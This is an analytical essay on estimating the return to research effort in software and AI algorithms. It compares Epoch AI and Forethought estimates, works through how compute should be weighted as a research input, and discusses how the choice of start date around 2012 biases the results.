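Start dates matter again when analysts estimate the return to research effort, r. Most of them use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, so the left side is its growth rate, and I is the research input. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises, and θ is a constant.

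Suppose efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_I. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. That happens only if the boost from growing effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty:

λ × g_I = β × g_A

r = λ / β = g_A / g_I

If efficiency doubles twice in the time that research input doubles once, r is 2. The calculation needs only two growth rates, so it is popular where data are scarce.

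Dividing output growth by input growth also gives a value for r even if the input had no effect on the output. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity in the United States grew 1.41 percent a year and research input grew 5.15 percent, which gives an r of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the whole equation to the yearly data and got a similar value, 0.25, but they could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect. The two series rise together so closely (their correlation is 0.974) that 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three years would for estimating λ and β separately.

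Epoch AI's best data is for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. It measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, and efficiency by playing strength, counting a gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Automated research could keep accelerating on its own if r is above 1, which remains quite possible because the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below that level.

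Forethought gives Epoch AI's median estimate for computer vision as 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate uses a single average growth rate for efficiency and a count of the people who published in the field. One average can't determine three unknowns, so the result depends heavily on Epoch AI's initial assumptions. The medians for other kinds of software range from 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under given limits) to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

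Forethought's best guess for AI software is roughly 1 to 4. Forethought starts near the computer-vision figure and raises it, perhaps doubling it each time, for improvements made after the main training and for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. It then cuts the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which computing hardware stops growing. Since 2012, researchers have kept reaching new scales of compute, each with its own easy discoveries, and fixed hardware would end that. Forethought presents these adjustments as judgements.

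### Compute as a missing input

The computer-vision estimate counts people and leaves out the machines they used for experiments. To include both, Cunningham and colleagues take a weighted average of their growth rates:

Growth of research input = (weight of people × growth of people) + (weight of compute × growth of compute)

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, provide a possible weight for compute. For image-classification and object-detection models from 2012 to 2021, they compared each model's improvement on earlier results with its training compute and the quality of its research team, which they inferred from its members' publication records. In their preferred version of the estimate for both tasks together, 1 percent more compute went with 0.176 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human capital with 0.298 percent. Compute's weight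 is therefore 0.176 / (0.176 + 0.298) = 37 percent. Across all versions, it ranges from 29 to 44 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues collect recent growth rates for AI companies. Algorithmic efficiency grows about 3-fold a year (1.58 doublings), staff at leading companies 2- to 3-fold, and the world's AI computing capacity 3.3-fold (1.72 doublings). If staff double each year and nothing else counts, r is 1.58 / 1 = 1.6. Adding compute gives:

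Growth of research input = 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 1.72 = 1.27 doublings a year

r = 1.58 / 1.27 = 1.25

If the number of researchers triples each year instead, r is about 1.0 whether or not the estimate includes compute, because the number of researchers and the amount of compute then grow at nearly the same rate. Leaving out compute inflates r only when compute grows faster than the number of researchers.

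The same steps work for other periods. The table gives growth in doublings a year.

| Software and period | Efficiency | People | Compute | r, people only | r, people and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms in general, about 1970 to 2014 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2022 | 1.34 | 0.96 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Leading AI companies, recent years | 1.58 | 1.0 | 1.72 | 1.6 | 1.25 |

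The first row uses Forethought's rough figures of 28 percent yearly growth in efficiency and 7 percent yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, with compute growing at the old rate. The second row uses growth in people inferred from r = 1.4, with compute doubling every six months, as it did for vision models.

When people are the only input counted, r ranges from 1.4 to 3.6. When compute is also counted, r ranges from 1.0 to 1.3, so much of the apparent disagreement between periods may come from leaving compute out. The evidence is limited, though, because there are only three rough rows and the calculation applies a weight estimated for image research after 2012 to very different kinds of software.

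That weight is doubtful. Besiroglu and colleagues measure progress by how well a model performs, and a model can perform better just because its developers trained it with more compute. Some of the 37 percent therefore reflects scaling rather than the discovery of better algorithms. If the weight were half as large, r for image recognition would be about 1.2. The weight could also be too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that research staff account for about a third of the cost of developing a model, which leaves up to two-thirds for compute. If companies divide their spending efficiently, so that cost shares match the true weights, r drops to about 0.8.

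Estimating whether AI could speed up its own development on fixed hardware requires another adjustment, because if compute doesn't grow, a 1 percent rise in researchers raises total research input by only 0.63 percent. An r of 1.0 for image recognition then becomes an effective return of 0.63, less than half the 1.4 obtained by counting people alone. Forethought replies that better algorithms also make experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. It adds that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This argument is good for methods that work at small scale but weaker for methods whose benefits appear only in large models.

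Training compute is also only a proxy for the compute that researchers use in experiments. The two grow at the same rate only if final runs keep a constant share of all research compute. If that share had fallen from half in 2012 to a tenth in 2024, experiment compute would have grown by an extra 0.26 doublings a year, and r for image recognition would drop from 1.0 to 0.9. For the leading companies, replacing the 3.3-fold growth in computing capacity with the 5-fold growth in frontier training compute lowers r from 1.25 to about 1.1. Neither growth rate measures experiment compute, since much of the world's computing capacity serves customers.

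### Before, at or after 2012

Only a window that starts well before 2012 can show whether algorithms improved faster after training compute began growing faster. When every input grows steadily, researchers can learn little from the data beyond the ratio of growth rates, as with American productivity. A sudden change in one input is more informative. If algorithmic progress sped up soon after compute growth did, that would suggest compute was an important input to research, while no change in its pace would suggest compute wasn't.

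The few early models were built for different tasks, so their results are hard to compare. Karpathy's rebuilt digit recogniser links the two periods, but it is a single small network. An analyst who uses a long window also has to estimate growth separately before and after the break, because dividing average growth rates assumes steady growth throughout.

Starting in 2012 solves the measurement problem. AlexNet has a known accuracy on a dataset that researchers still use, and its design is public, so others can retrain it. Most studies of algorithmic efficiency start in or near 2012, which makes them easier to compare. That start date is sensible for studying what drove deep learning forward after it took off.

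However, the assumption of steady growth fits poorly just after the break, because efficiency takes years to catch up when research input speeds up. Suppose that r is exactly 1 and that research input, after a long period of growing 1.5-fold a year, suddenly starts growing 2.7-fold a year. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth over the next five years then gives 0.82 instead of 1 if λ is 1, and 0.68 if λ is 0.5. The larger error may be more realistic, since the two effects that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate for compute and human capital add up to a little under 0.5. An estimate from the first years after the break could therefore be biased downward by this lag and upward by leaving out compute.

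The estimates also depend on which researchers are counted. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is new, a narrow measure of research input can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Suppose, for example, that the number of deep learning specialists rose from 100 to 10,000 while the number of all machine learning researchers rose from 5,000 to 20,000. If efficiency doubled five times over the same period, r would be 0.75 by the narrow count and 2.5 by the broad one. This problem is smaller when the window starts later.

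Starting in 2015 or 2018 has other advantages. Many laboratories had made the one-time switch to graphics chips by then, there are far more models to study, and the results are closer to present conditions. This is probably the best choice for forecasting the next few years. But a late window is short and provides no evidence about the break.

Both growth rates should be measured over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1 by dividing 3-fold growth in efficiency by 3-fold growth in research input. The efficiency figure comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023, but the staff figures begin in 2022 or later, when leading companies were hiring very quickly. If research input over the longer period grew at the rate implied by the image-recognition row, the same efficiency figure would give an r of about 1.2.
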